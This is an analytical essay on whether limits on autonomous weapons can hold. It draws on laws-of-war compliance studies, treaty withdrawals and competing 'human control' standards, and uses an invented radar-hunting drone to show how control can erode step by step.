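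City bombing fits premise 2 much better. Britain, France and Germany promised at the outbreak of war not to bomb civilians, but no treaty defined what counted as a military target in a city or how much error was acceptable. At night crews often missed by miles, and neither side could tell the other's navigation mistakes from a change of policy. German aircraft hit London in August 1940, apparently by accident. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered the bombing of London.

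Of the three limits, the vague one failed and one of the two clear ones held. We would expect this if clarity is necessary for a limit to hold but not sufficient, though three cases are far too few to establish that.

Legro's own explanation is the culture of the armed forces, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. He inferred these beliefs from sources such as internal correspondence, planning documents and exercises, not simply from what the services later did. The German navy saw the submarine as its weapon against British trade, and the rule restricted that use. The German army planned for fast offensives, in which gas would have contaminated the ground its own troops had to cross. Britain's air force had justified its independence by promising to win wars through bombing. In each case, the service's preferred way of fighting predicted its conduct better than the strength of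 the rule did.

Morrow disputes this for bombing, arguing that Germany was willing to bomb civilians and, later in the war, could not answer the British and American campaign. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since the German army may have disliked gas partly because years of prohibition and public disgust had discouraged officers from making careers out of it. Still, the submarine case is hard to explain away. An army that builds its plans around drones that find their own targets will probably treat a rule against them the way the German navy treated the 1936 protocol, however well the rule is drafted.

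### Morrow's ranking of the laws of war

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) covers many more wars. It uses a dataset on the interstate wars of the twentieth century from *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006). Each case is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, so Germany's treatment of British prisoners and Britain's treatment of German prisoners are two cases.

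The fullest account of the method is in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), draft chapters for his later book. Morrow placed each case on a four-step scale of compliance and estimated how the likelihood of each step changes with the enemy's conduct, treaty ratification and other factors, such as whether the state is a democracy. Since each side's behaviour influences the other's, he used a statistical correction to avoid exaggerating reciprocity. Of 947 cases, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

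The issue at stake made the largest difference. Ranked from best average compliance to worst, the eight issues were:

1. chemical and biological weapons
2. armistices and ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. aerial bombing
5. protection of cultural property
6. treatment of the wounded
7. prisoners of war
8. treatment of civilians

Gas ranks first, as Schelling would have expected, though its record depends partly on standard scores that Morrow assigned where he had no information on a side's conduct. That seems reasonable for a weapon whose use usually gets noticed. But the rest of the list doesn't run from clear rules to vague ones. Aerial bombing ranks above prisoners of war, even though no treaty on bombing was in force and governments had written detailed conventions on prisoners. Part of the reason may be that many air forces were too weak to bomb much.

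Morrow thinks the order follows how easily individuals can break the rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. Pilots and ship captains have more freedom, and any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. When individuals break the rule, the enemy cannot tell whether they are following a policy or are out of control, and this causes false alarms.

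Morrow's evidence on clarity is mixed. He reports, with some surprise, that when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, states responded to legally doubtful violations about as strongly as to clear ones. Clarity strengthened the response only when at least one side had not ratified. Yet a few pages later he concludes that states respond more strongly to clear violations, and that reciprocity needs bright lines to separate deliberate breaches from accidents. His data can't really settle the question, because he found only ten cases in clear legal dispute between sides that had both ratified, and both sides behaved well in all of them. Perhaps armies that mostly obey the law commit only arguable violations.

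He also found that losing a war reduces compliance, but that the issue a rule covers and the enemy's own conduct have larger effects. This is mildly encouraging for any limit that must hold when a war is going badly.

Rules on autonomous weapons could fall at either end of Morrow's ranking. Only a government or a high command can decide to buy thousands of drones with no radio link. But a drone unit may be able to enlarge the search area on a laptop, and a rule against that would be closer to the rules on prisoners.

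### A ban and a percentage

Cluster munitions allow a fairly direct comparison between a ban and a numerical limit. These are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter smaller bomblets, some of which don't explode on impact and go on killing people for years. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty that prohibits members from using, making, transferring or stockpiling them. The United States wanted to keep the weapon and chose a numerical limit. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that would restrict American forces after 2018 to cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded.

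The Pentagon did not acquire enough munitions that met the standard. In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, it replaced the policy with one that let commanders use the old stocks until better ones arrived, and set no date for replacing them. In 2023 the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary ammunition. The Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent, but clearance teams have often found higher rates on battlefields than manufacturers find in tests.

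A one per cent limit on the failure rate is clear, since a given stock of shells either meets it or doesn't. But the result depends on how and where somebody tests the shells, and in practice only the owner has the results. An enemy who finds unexploded bomblets in a field cannot work out an arsenal's failure rate from them, though a single bomblet is enough to show that somebody has used a cluster munition. An enemy would have the same trouble checking a thirty-minute limit on a drone's search.

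The comparison is somewhat biased against the numerical limit. The American policy was internal to one department, and a later memo was enough to undo it. The treaty bound states that had already decided they could do without cluster munitions, and few of them have since fought a war in which they would have wanted them. Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States never joined. Britain is probably the best evidence for the ban, because it had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and then destroyed its stocks.

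Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. It was the first member to do so, and it was already preparing to leave the landmine ban as well.

### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 treaty on antipersonnel mines draws its line at something very like human control. It prohibits mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not a similar charge that a soldier watches and detonates himself.

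In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland announced in April that it intended to leave too. The five parliaments agreed, and the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. None of these countries was at war, but all of them border Russia, the enemy they had in mind. Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so their own restraint was not leading Russia to show any.

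Ukraine could not leave as easily, because if a state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, the treaty delays its withdrawal until the conflict ends. Ukraine accepted antipersonnel mines from the United States in November 2024, while it was still bound by the treaty. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation, a step the treaty does not provide for.

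The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, notes that a state may break a law of war that disadvantages it if it would gain even when the enemy breaks the law too. A small country with a long land border may well think it would gain from using mines even if its enemy also used them.

In the earlier model, clarity mainly affects *q*, the chance that the enemy notices a breach and treats it as one. It has little effect on what an army gains by cheating, or on how much worse off the army would be if both sides gave up the limit. When *q* is already close to 1, as it is for a country that announces its withdrawal, the outcome depends on the army's interests, and in 2025 those interests favoured mines.

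The clarity of the mine ban still affected how these governments abandoned it. They had to announce their withdrawal, put it to their parliaments and wait six months, all in view of their neighbours and enemies. A government that had promised only "appropriate" restraint in its use of mines could have laid the same minefields and claimed to be keeping its promise.

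## What the human-control standards say

The sceptical argument's third premise is that human control over weapons comes in degrees. But a rule can draw a sharp line through something continuous, as a speed limit does, so the premise needs checking against the standards' wording.

To compare the wordings, suppose an army sends a drone with no radio link to look for air-defence radars in a 50-kilometre square behind enemy lines. For up to six hours it listens for signals that match its stored profiles. It dives at the first radar it finds, or destroys itself if it finds none. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar signals, has worked in roughly this way since the 1990s. In this example, the officers who planned the mission studied the area just before launch and saw no civilians near the likely radar sites. But the radars are on trucks, and by the fifth hour one may have parked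 beside a block of flats.

The main doubts here concern the large engagement window and the lack of supervision, not the target class. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars, along with tanks and warships, as objects that are military by nature and therefore much less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that every hour there is a 5 per cent chance of some change on the ground that would have made the officers call off the strike. The chance that their information is still good is about 97 per cent after half an hour, 74 per cent after six hours and 29 per cent after a day. A longer search window is worse, but there is no particular hour at which it becomes too long, so any limit has to come from the rule.

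### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the US government called it a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level may depend on the weapon, the kind of warfare, and which of the weapon's functions is in question. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that judgment over the use of force means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

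The commander in the example made all of those decisions before launch, so the radar drone probably passes, and probably still would if the search lasted a day. A critic could object that a day is too long for the judgment to count as appropriate, but there is nothing in the directive to settle the disagreement.

One provision requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or get further instructions. This constrains engineers, because a drone that leaves its intended area or keeps searching for targets after its intended time violates the provision. However, the provision does not limit how much time the commander may intend, which could be twenty-four hours.

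The directive is more definite about who has to approve a weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

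Besides the supervised defences of ships and bases, the exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The radar drone is unsupervised and searches for its targets, so it fits none of the exemptions. The line is fairly clear, but crossing it only means that officials have to consider the weapon, and they may approve it. The directive does not rule out any type of autonomous weapon in advance.

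The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". In the usual sense this is wrong, since the operator of the radar drone does not choose which radar it attacks. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch, but in that sense almost any weapon has a human in the loop, including one that searches for targets for a week. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

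In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. But reliability does not ensure human control, since a perfectly reliable drone could still search for radars on its own for a month.

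The directive is also only Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it with a new document, as it did with its 1 per cent limit on unexploded bomblets.

### The Senate's list

Congress may write the American standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that operators be able to supervise the weapon, receive adequate data from it, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets.

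Several of these requirements are closer to yes-or-no questions than anything in the directive, such as whether an operator has some means of stopping the weapon. Read strictly, the draft would rule out the radar drone even if its search were shortened to half an hour, because nobody can supervise it, intervene or take over after launch.

The committee may not have intended the strict reading, since the same draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of them. A lawyer for the Pentagon could argue that a self-destruct timer is a method of termination, or that a drone with a radio meets the requirement because it allows for supervision, even if its crew switches the radio off to avoid detection. The records would help American investigators reconstruct an attack if the drone or its data survived, but the enemy would not see them.

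NOTUS points out that the draft still doesn't explain what appropriate human judgment would look like. The same text does set a clear line on nuclear weapons, categorically prohibiting the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate one. When NOTUS reported on the bill in the summer, it was one committee's proposal and had not reached the Senate floor. The House of Representatives would also have to agree before any of it could become law.

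### "Meaningful human control"

The British group Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. In a memorandum for CCW delegates later that year, the group said the people responsible should know about the target area, why a specific object had been suggested as a target, and what effects the attack would have. It added that a person should take a positive step to start the attack and be accountable for the result.

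On this account the radar drone seems to fail, because nobody knows which radar it will attack or what is next to it. But that depends on whether the "individual attack" is the dive onto the radar, which no person controlled in any detail, or the whole mission, which a person planned, started and can be held responsible for.

Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) explains the idea through two cases that the group expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. These cases are useful because almost everyone can agree that both fail, but the radar drone, like most weapons that armies want, falls somewhere between them.

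Article 36 still rejects token human involvement. In its comments on a UN draft, Article 36 (2024) supported treating a weapon as autonomous if it needs only "nominal human input" after activation. In the same comments, it uses "meaningful human control" interchangeably with the UN's wording of the time, "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", although the first phrase began as a demand about each attack and the second explicitly varies with the context.

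Campaigners also differ over what people should control. Human Rights Watch (2025) calls for control "over the use of force", while Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, refers to control "over weapons systems". Presumably neither organisation sees a conflict. But an officer can control the use of force by deciding whether to launch, whereas control over a weapon suggests being able to affect it after launch. The coalition adds that users need a functional understanding of the weapon. This would count against a crew that did not know how the radar drone recognises its targets, though understanding comes in degrees too.

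Some governments have interpreted the phrase much more loosely. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the Dutch government's advisers on international affairs and law endorsed meaningful human control but placed it in a "wider loop" that includes choosing the target, choosing the weapon and planning the attack. A person can then exercise control without any contact with the weapon after launch. The advisers could therefore accept the radar drone, even though Article 36 had used the same phrase to demand control over each attack.

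American diplomats have used this disagreement to argue against such phrases. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the United States told the expert group that states interpret human control and related terms differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and specific measures instead. The point is fair, although Washington had its own reasons to resist a new standard and the word "appropriate" is no more precise.

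### The UN text

The expert group under the CCW has produced the most widely supported text, which is surprisingly clear about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. On the last day of the talks, according to a United Nations machine transcript, the chair recorded his understanding that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also drew much the same distinction as the US directive between a particular formation and a type of target, so the definition includes a weapon that selects its own targets within a class. The radar drone is therefore clearly a lethal autonomous weapon in the group's sense.

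The group did not manage anything similar for control. In December 2025, the key paragraph of its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), began by stating that "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Under the draft, states should do this through measures such as a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it destroy itself.

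The radar drone is limited to a short list of targets, six hours, a defined square and one attack, and it has a self-destruct mechanism. It appears to satisfy nearly all of these measures, and a twenty-four-hour version would do almost as well. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that in the September 2026 debate the ICRC's delegate wanted to keep the measures and insisted that all of them are necessary. The delegate also confirmed that they set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that a user *can* do something.

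An earlier version set a firmer limit on targets by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft omitted this restriction. The ICRC wanted it restored and gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. Under the earlier restriction, an army could have sent the drone after radars but not after buses, however short the search.

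By September the chair had also changed the central phrase to "control and human judgment", and the new order mattered to several delegations. Israel's delegate told the United Nations debate that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that people keep control while the weapon operates. The delegate thought people could exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain's delegate likewise regarded human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that the law may require. By contrast, Bonnie Docherty urged states in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment".

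The main disagreement was over whether people must be able to act after launch. One proposed edit would have required them to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon. The radar drone would have failed this requirement because its crew can do nothing after launch. Singapore objected that it seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could meet it in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. Canada thought people could exercise control directly or indirectly, and before an attack as well as during it. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

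Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. So two states could accept the same paragraph while one believed it had to limit the duration of every search and the other believed it could choose a different measure.

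The chair tried to make the text more precise. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 3 September that he had replaced wording such as "substantially" with "material" because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. The new wording seems to make little difference, because whether a change is material is also a matter of degree, though lawyers may be more used to arguing about it.

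The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Two days later, AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the text was not yet public. The chair described it the following week at a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may do so directly or indirectly, which suggests that Canada's reading was closer to the result than Bangladesh's.

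The final negotiations also seem to have removed one of the text's clearer provisions. Docherty had praised the draft for ensuring that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. That would have been close to a yes-or-no test, at least before words like "material" weakened it. At the United Nations meeting, France said the adopted report lacked limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters, among other elements. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in major changes at the last minute.

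Hours before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the later meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. A state that takes this view can defend almost any engagement window by claiming that its own method of control was adequate.

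Panama's delegate rejected the suggestion that human control is vague, saying that states had discussed it in depth for more than ten years. The discussion has clarified which things people might control. But Russia and Panama can both endorse the adopted text while disagreeing about whether it restricts anything, and more discussion of the same kind might not change that.

At the CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, a majority of countries wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the expert group has a two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument. The group may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, Anews reports. States could still put numbers or firm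 prohibitions into the instrument, but they decide by consensus, so any state that wanted looser wording in September can block them.

### How much control is enough

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) tried to specify what the official texts leave open, proposing three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz later worked on the new version, so their account is unsurprisingly compatible with the directive.

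Horowitz and Scharre's components identify some clear failures. A crew that launches the radar drone without knowing what it hunts has not made an informed decision, and an army that never tested the drone has no grounds for trusting it. A well-trained crew with a well-tested drone is harder to assess. Six hours after launch, the crew still knows a great deal about the weapon but less about the context, and Horowitz and Scharre do not specify how much less is too little. They were wary of a standard so strict that it would condemn weapons armies had long used without controversy. That is reasonable, but it makes the standard depend partly on existing practice, which can change.

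*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and colleagues wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, is more practical. It divides the ways of keeping control into measures that apply to the weapon, its surroundings and its users. An army can restrict the weapon's targets and how long and how widely it operates, keep civilians out of the area, for instance with warnings or barriers, and have people supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

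This list makes it much easier to see what is wrong with the radar drone. The army has limited the targets, time and area, but it can't keep civilians away from enemy territory and has given up supervision. It should therefore tighten the remaining limits, perhaps by searching a smaller square for one hour instead of six. The list doesn't set a size for the square because the right combination of limits depends on the circumstances. If the army replies that good intelligence makes six hours safe enough, the dispute is about the quality of its intelligence, which the enemy cannot inspect.

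In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the existing law of war sets a minimum, and that whatever the phrase comes to mean, it must not weaken the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to avoid harming civilians.

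The radar drone can fall below this floor, but whether it does depends on the facts. The officers have to estimate the harm to civilians without knowing where in 2,500 square kilometres the strike will happen. That is easy enough in a desert. If many of the places where a radar truck could park are next to housing, the officers may have no honest basis for expecting the harm to be proportionate, and then the launch is unlawful whether the search lasts six hours or one.

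Existing law also requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Neither can become apparent to a crew that has no contact with its drone. If the law required armies to keep some means of finding out, using the radar drone would be illegal. But the duty as written applies only once one of these facts becomes apparent, and states such as Singapore and Turkey clearly do not think they must be able to intervene throughout an attack.

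Crootof's floor rests on rules that states already accept, which is an advantage. It therefore gives campaigners less than they want, since they took up the phrase "meaningful human control" largely because they thought existing law was not enough. It also leaves the sceptic's worry mostly unanswered, because proportionality is itself a matter of degree, and an enemy looking at a destroyed radar and a damaged block of flats cannot tell what the officers expected when they launched.

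Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini come closest to a bright line. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) builds on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human involvement. At the top, a person selects the target, perhaps from candidates that software suggests. Further down, software selects the target and a person must approve it. Below that, a person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the bottom nobody is involved after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the highest levels of control by default. States could agree in advance on rules that allow less control for particular weapons and uses, and a veto might be enough for a system that defends a ship against incoming missiles.

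The radar drone would fail under the default unless states had agreed on an exception for it, because software selects the radar and nobody approves the choice. It would fail as clearly after ten minutes of searching as after six hours. The default depends on whether a person selected that radar, so nobody has to choose a cutoff on a sliding scale. But the default would forbid a great many weapons that armies already own or want, and most of the bargaining would be over the exceptions. An army with a stock of radar-hunting drones would presumably want an exception for radars, and somebody would then have to decide how long the drones could search.

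## How control can shrink without an obvious breach

An army that gets an exception for its radar-hunting drones will probably want them to search a little longer the next year. The sceptical argument's fourth premise is that war rewards each small reduction in human control. If so, a graded standard is at risk even among officers who mean to keep it, because each step looks much like the one before.

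Boulanin and colleagues describe the danger as a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. The engagement window covers time and space. The target class and supervision largely determine how well anyone understands what the weapon is about to hit.

### Why armies loosen control

Jamming lengthens the window between an operator's last decision and the strike, because it cuts the radio link the operator needs to control the drone. A drone travelling at 100 km/h flies without operator control for three minutes if jamming covers the last 5 km of its flight, and for half an hour if it covers the last 50 km. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delays and unreliable signals among the difficulties of using robots in harsh military conditions. A commander facing heavy jamming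 can accept the longer window or lose most of the drones.

The search area grows because targets move. Ten minutes after being spotted, a tank driving at 20 km/h can be anywhere within 3.3 km of its original position, a circle of about 35 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the circle covers 140 square kilometres, and after 34 minutes it covers 400. Doubling the delay quadruples the area, so a slightly slower headquarters needs a much larger search area to attack the same tank.

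The target class widens partly because the enemy's vehicles change. If the enemy welds cages onto its tanks and drapes them with nets, they no longer look much like the images stored in the drone. The simplest fix is to set the software to accept a looser match. The list of permitted targets stays the same, but the drone will now attack some things it would earlier have ignored, perhaps including a few tractors. If the enemy starts moving its infantry in lorries, the army may also add lorries to the list.

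Decoys can narrow or widen the class of targets. A commander who keeps losing drones to inflatable tanks might narrow it by requiring more evidence before an attack, such as engine heat. He might also widen it to include fuel trucks, since decoys don't need fuel.

Supervision weakens because operators are scarce. Two hundred trained operators can supervise 200 drones if each watches one, and 6,000 if each watches thirty. Jamming can make the shortage look less serious, because a drone that has lost contact sends no alerts, and an operator with a quiet screen seems able to take on more drones.

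Some pressures lead an army to tighten control. A drone that searches a large area is more likely to find the army's own tanks, and a commander who has lost a crew that way may cut the window sharply. So premise 4 is too strong if it means that every reduction in control helps the army. The sceptic needs only enough reductions to help that the army makes more of them than it reverses. The risk to its own troops also gives the army little reason to tighten control far behind enemy lines, where it has few troops but civilians may still live.

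### Thirteen doublings

The drone in this example and all its numbers are invented. At first, an operator picks out one tank on a video feed. If the tank drives off or the link fails, the drone may look for it within 1 square kilometre for up to 15 minutes and attack it. While the link works, the drone alerts the operator whenever it sees a possible match, about 20 times an hour, and the operator can call off the attack. The army then loosens the rules over 27 months.

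| Month | Search area | Longest search | Permitted targets | Drones per operator | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 km² | 15 minutes | The tank the operator chose | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 6 | 4 km² | 30 minutes | Any tank in the formation the operator chose | 2 | 90 seconds |
| 12 | 16 km² | 1 hour | Any tank | 5 | 36 seconds |
| 18 | 64 km² | 2 hours | Any armoured vehicle | 10 | 18 seconds |
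| 24 | 256 km² | 4 hours | Armoured vehicles, and trucks that tow guns | 20 | 9 seconds |
| 27 | 400 km² | 6 hours | Any vehicle that looks military | 30 | 6 seconds |

The area is 400 times as large and the search 24 times as long, so area multiplied by time rises 9,600-fold. The army could get there in only about thirteen doublings, one every two months, or in about 96 increases of 10 per cent, slightly less than one a week. An operator with thirty drones gets 600 alerts an hour, so he has six seconds for each if he never looks away.

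It is hard to say when the commander stopped exercising "appropriate" judgment. Someone who thinks a person must choose each target would say this happened before month 12, by which time the drone could attack a tank that nobody had pointed out. Someone mainly worried about supervision needs to know how long a proper look takes. If it takes 20 seconds, an operator can manage nine drones, so supervision failed between months 12 and 18. Under the US directive, an army lawyer could argue that the commander never stopped, having set the area and time at every stage.

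Boulanin and colleagues offer a legal test that requires the user to be reasonably certain about the effects of the attack. Suppose civilian vehicles that the software might mistake for targets turn up at random, at an average rate of one per hour in any 100 square kilometres. The chance that at least one turns up during a full search is 0.25 per cent at the start, 2 per cent at month 6, 15 per cent at month 12 and 72 per cent at month 18. By month 24 it is practically certain. The drone won't necessarily attack such a vehicle, but the commander can no longer count on there being none.

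By this test, most of the certainty disappears in half a year, in the middle of the process. But the change still happens in steps, as the figure rises from 15 per cent to 27, then 47, then 72. The timing also depends on the traffic. With a tenth as many civilian vehicles, the same rise would come about seven months later, and an army that wanted to continue could say that the roads were empty.

The army could have clearly failed the standard by month 27 even if no single change made the difference, just as a man can be clearly bald even though no single hair made the difference. In practice, though, an officer who objects at month 14 has to explain what has become unacceptable since month 12, and he probably can't.

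The standard may also change to fit the practice. Hepworth and colleagues think that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that it will hold armies back as machines improve. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on how a good officer states the goal, sets the acceptable risk and leaves the details to subordinates. They concede that some principles of this kind of command apply only partly to machines. But an army that adopted the idea could describe the drone at month 27 as a subordinate with clear orders, and would have little reason to think anything had gone wrong.

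### What turns small steps into a slope

An army could take two small steps toward less human control and stop, so listing the steps doesn't show that it will take them all. There also has to be a reason why the early steps make the later ones more likely.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh studied how this happens in legislatures and courts. He defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. He thinks the metaphor hides several quite different processes, and two of them fit the drone well.

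One way control can shrink is that a first step can make the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city considers putting cameras on its street lamps. If cost didn't matter, 60 per cent of voters would want cameras with face recognition, 20 per cent would want cameras without it, and 20 per cent would want none. But 30 per cent of the people who like cameras think they cost too much, so at first only 42 per cent would vote for face recognition, while 56 per cent would vote for plain cameras. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and 60 per cent will support adding face recognition if it costs nothing extra, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

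This could explain the step from any tank in a chosen formation to any tank at all. The army paid for a camera and a recognition computer on each drone so that the drone could find a chosen tank again after losing its link. The drone then needs little more than a new mission file to attack other tanks. An officer who would never have bought a drone for that purpose may not want to waste one that can already do it.

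Control can also shrink because people don't examine small changes closely. Volokh writes that when judges apply a vague rule, most observers will accept a range of decisions as reasonable. If earlier cases are similar, a judge is likely to assume that they reflect a settled rule, and to be sceptical only of a case that is very different from the rest. The rule can spread this way even if every judge is trying to apply it faithfully.

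When the army doubles the drone's search time from one hour to two, the legal adviser who reviews the change will probably compare the new limit with the previous one. The increase looks modest, and he has more important matters to deal with. He may also be new to the job. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people tend to infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound. A new adviser who inherits a one-hour limit may therefore assume that someone had good reason to think an hour was safe, and that two hours can't be very different.

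In the army's case the written rules change, but practice can also change while the rules stay the same. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explains how in *Friendly Fire*, his study of an accident in 1994 in which two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Snook examined the individuals, the groups and the whole organisation, and concluded that everyone had behaved much as one would expect. He attributed much of the accident to "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from written procedure.

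Drift is most likely to affect how drones are supervised. Suppose an army is short of staff, but its manual still requires one operator for every five drones. One night an operator falls ill, and a colleague takes over his five drones as well as his own. Nothing goes wrong, so the unit does it again the following week. After a few months, ten drones is the normal load. When headquarters eventually writes ten into the manual, it thinks it is only recording what its best units already do.

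Drift complicates the sceptical argument because it can erode precise rules as well as vague ones. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a column for safety managers, warns that behaviour becomes loose when procedures are too tight. On a busy night, operators would presumably stop following a rule that they must study every alert for a full minute. An auditor could still measure how far practice had departed from that rule, which would not be possible if the manual only required "appropriate" supervision.

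An army might try to avoid drift with a more sensible rule, such as five drones per operator near villages and fifteen in open country. But it would then have to classify every square kilometre and reassign operators as drones cross between types of area. Volokh, in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, points out that intermediate positions can fail simply because they are a burden to administer. Tired headquarters staff may well choose one limit for all areas, and the shortage of operators will favour a high one.

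*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, gives a somewhat more hopeful account of the 1994 shootdown. It attributes accidents to inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation, which implies that a higher level could notice the drift and correct it. But commanders at headquarters have to want to correct it, and in the drone's case they are the ones who need more drones in the air.

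An army may also loosen control deliberately, in steps that its enemy will find hard to answer. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Dan Altman (2015) argues that states in a crisis often make gains by taking what they want and leaving the other side to decide whether it is worth fighting over, rather than by making credible threats, as is usually thought. He also argues that they look for places where the other side's red line is weak. He examined every seizure of territory of this kind since 1918 and found that two-thirds involved either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. Such areas presumably make up far less than two-thirds of the territory that states might want to seize, which suggests that vague red lines attract challenges.

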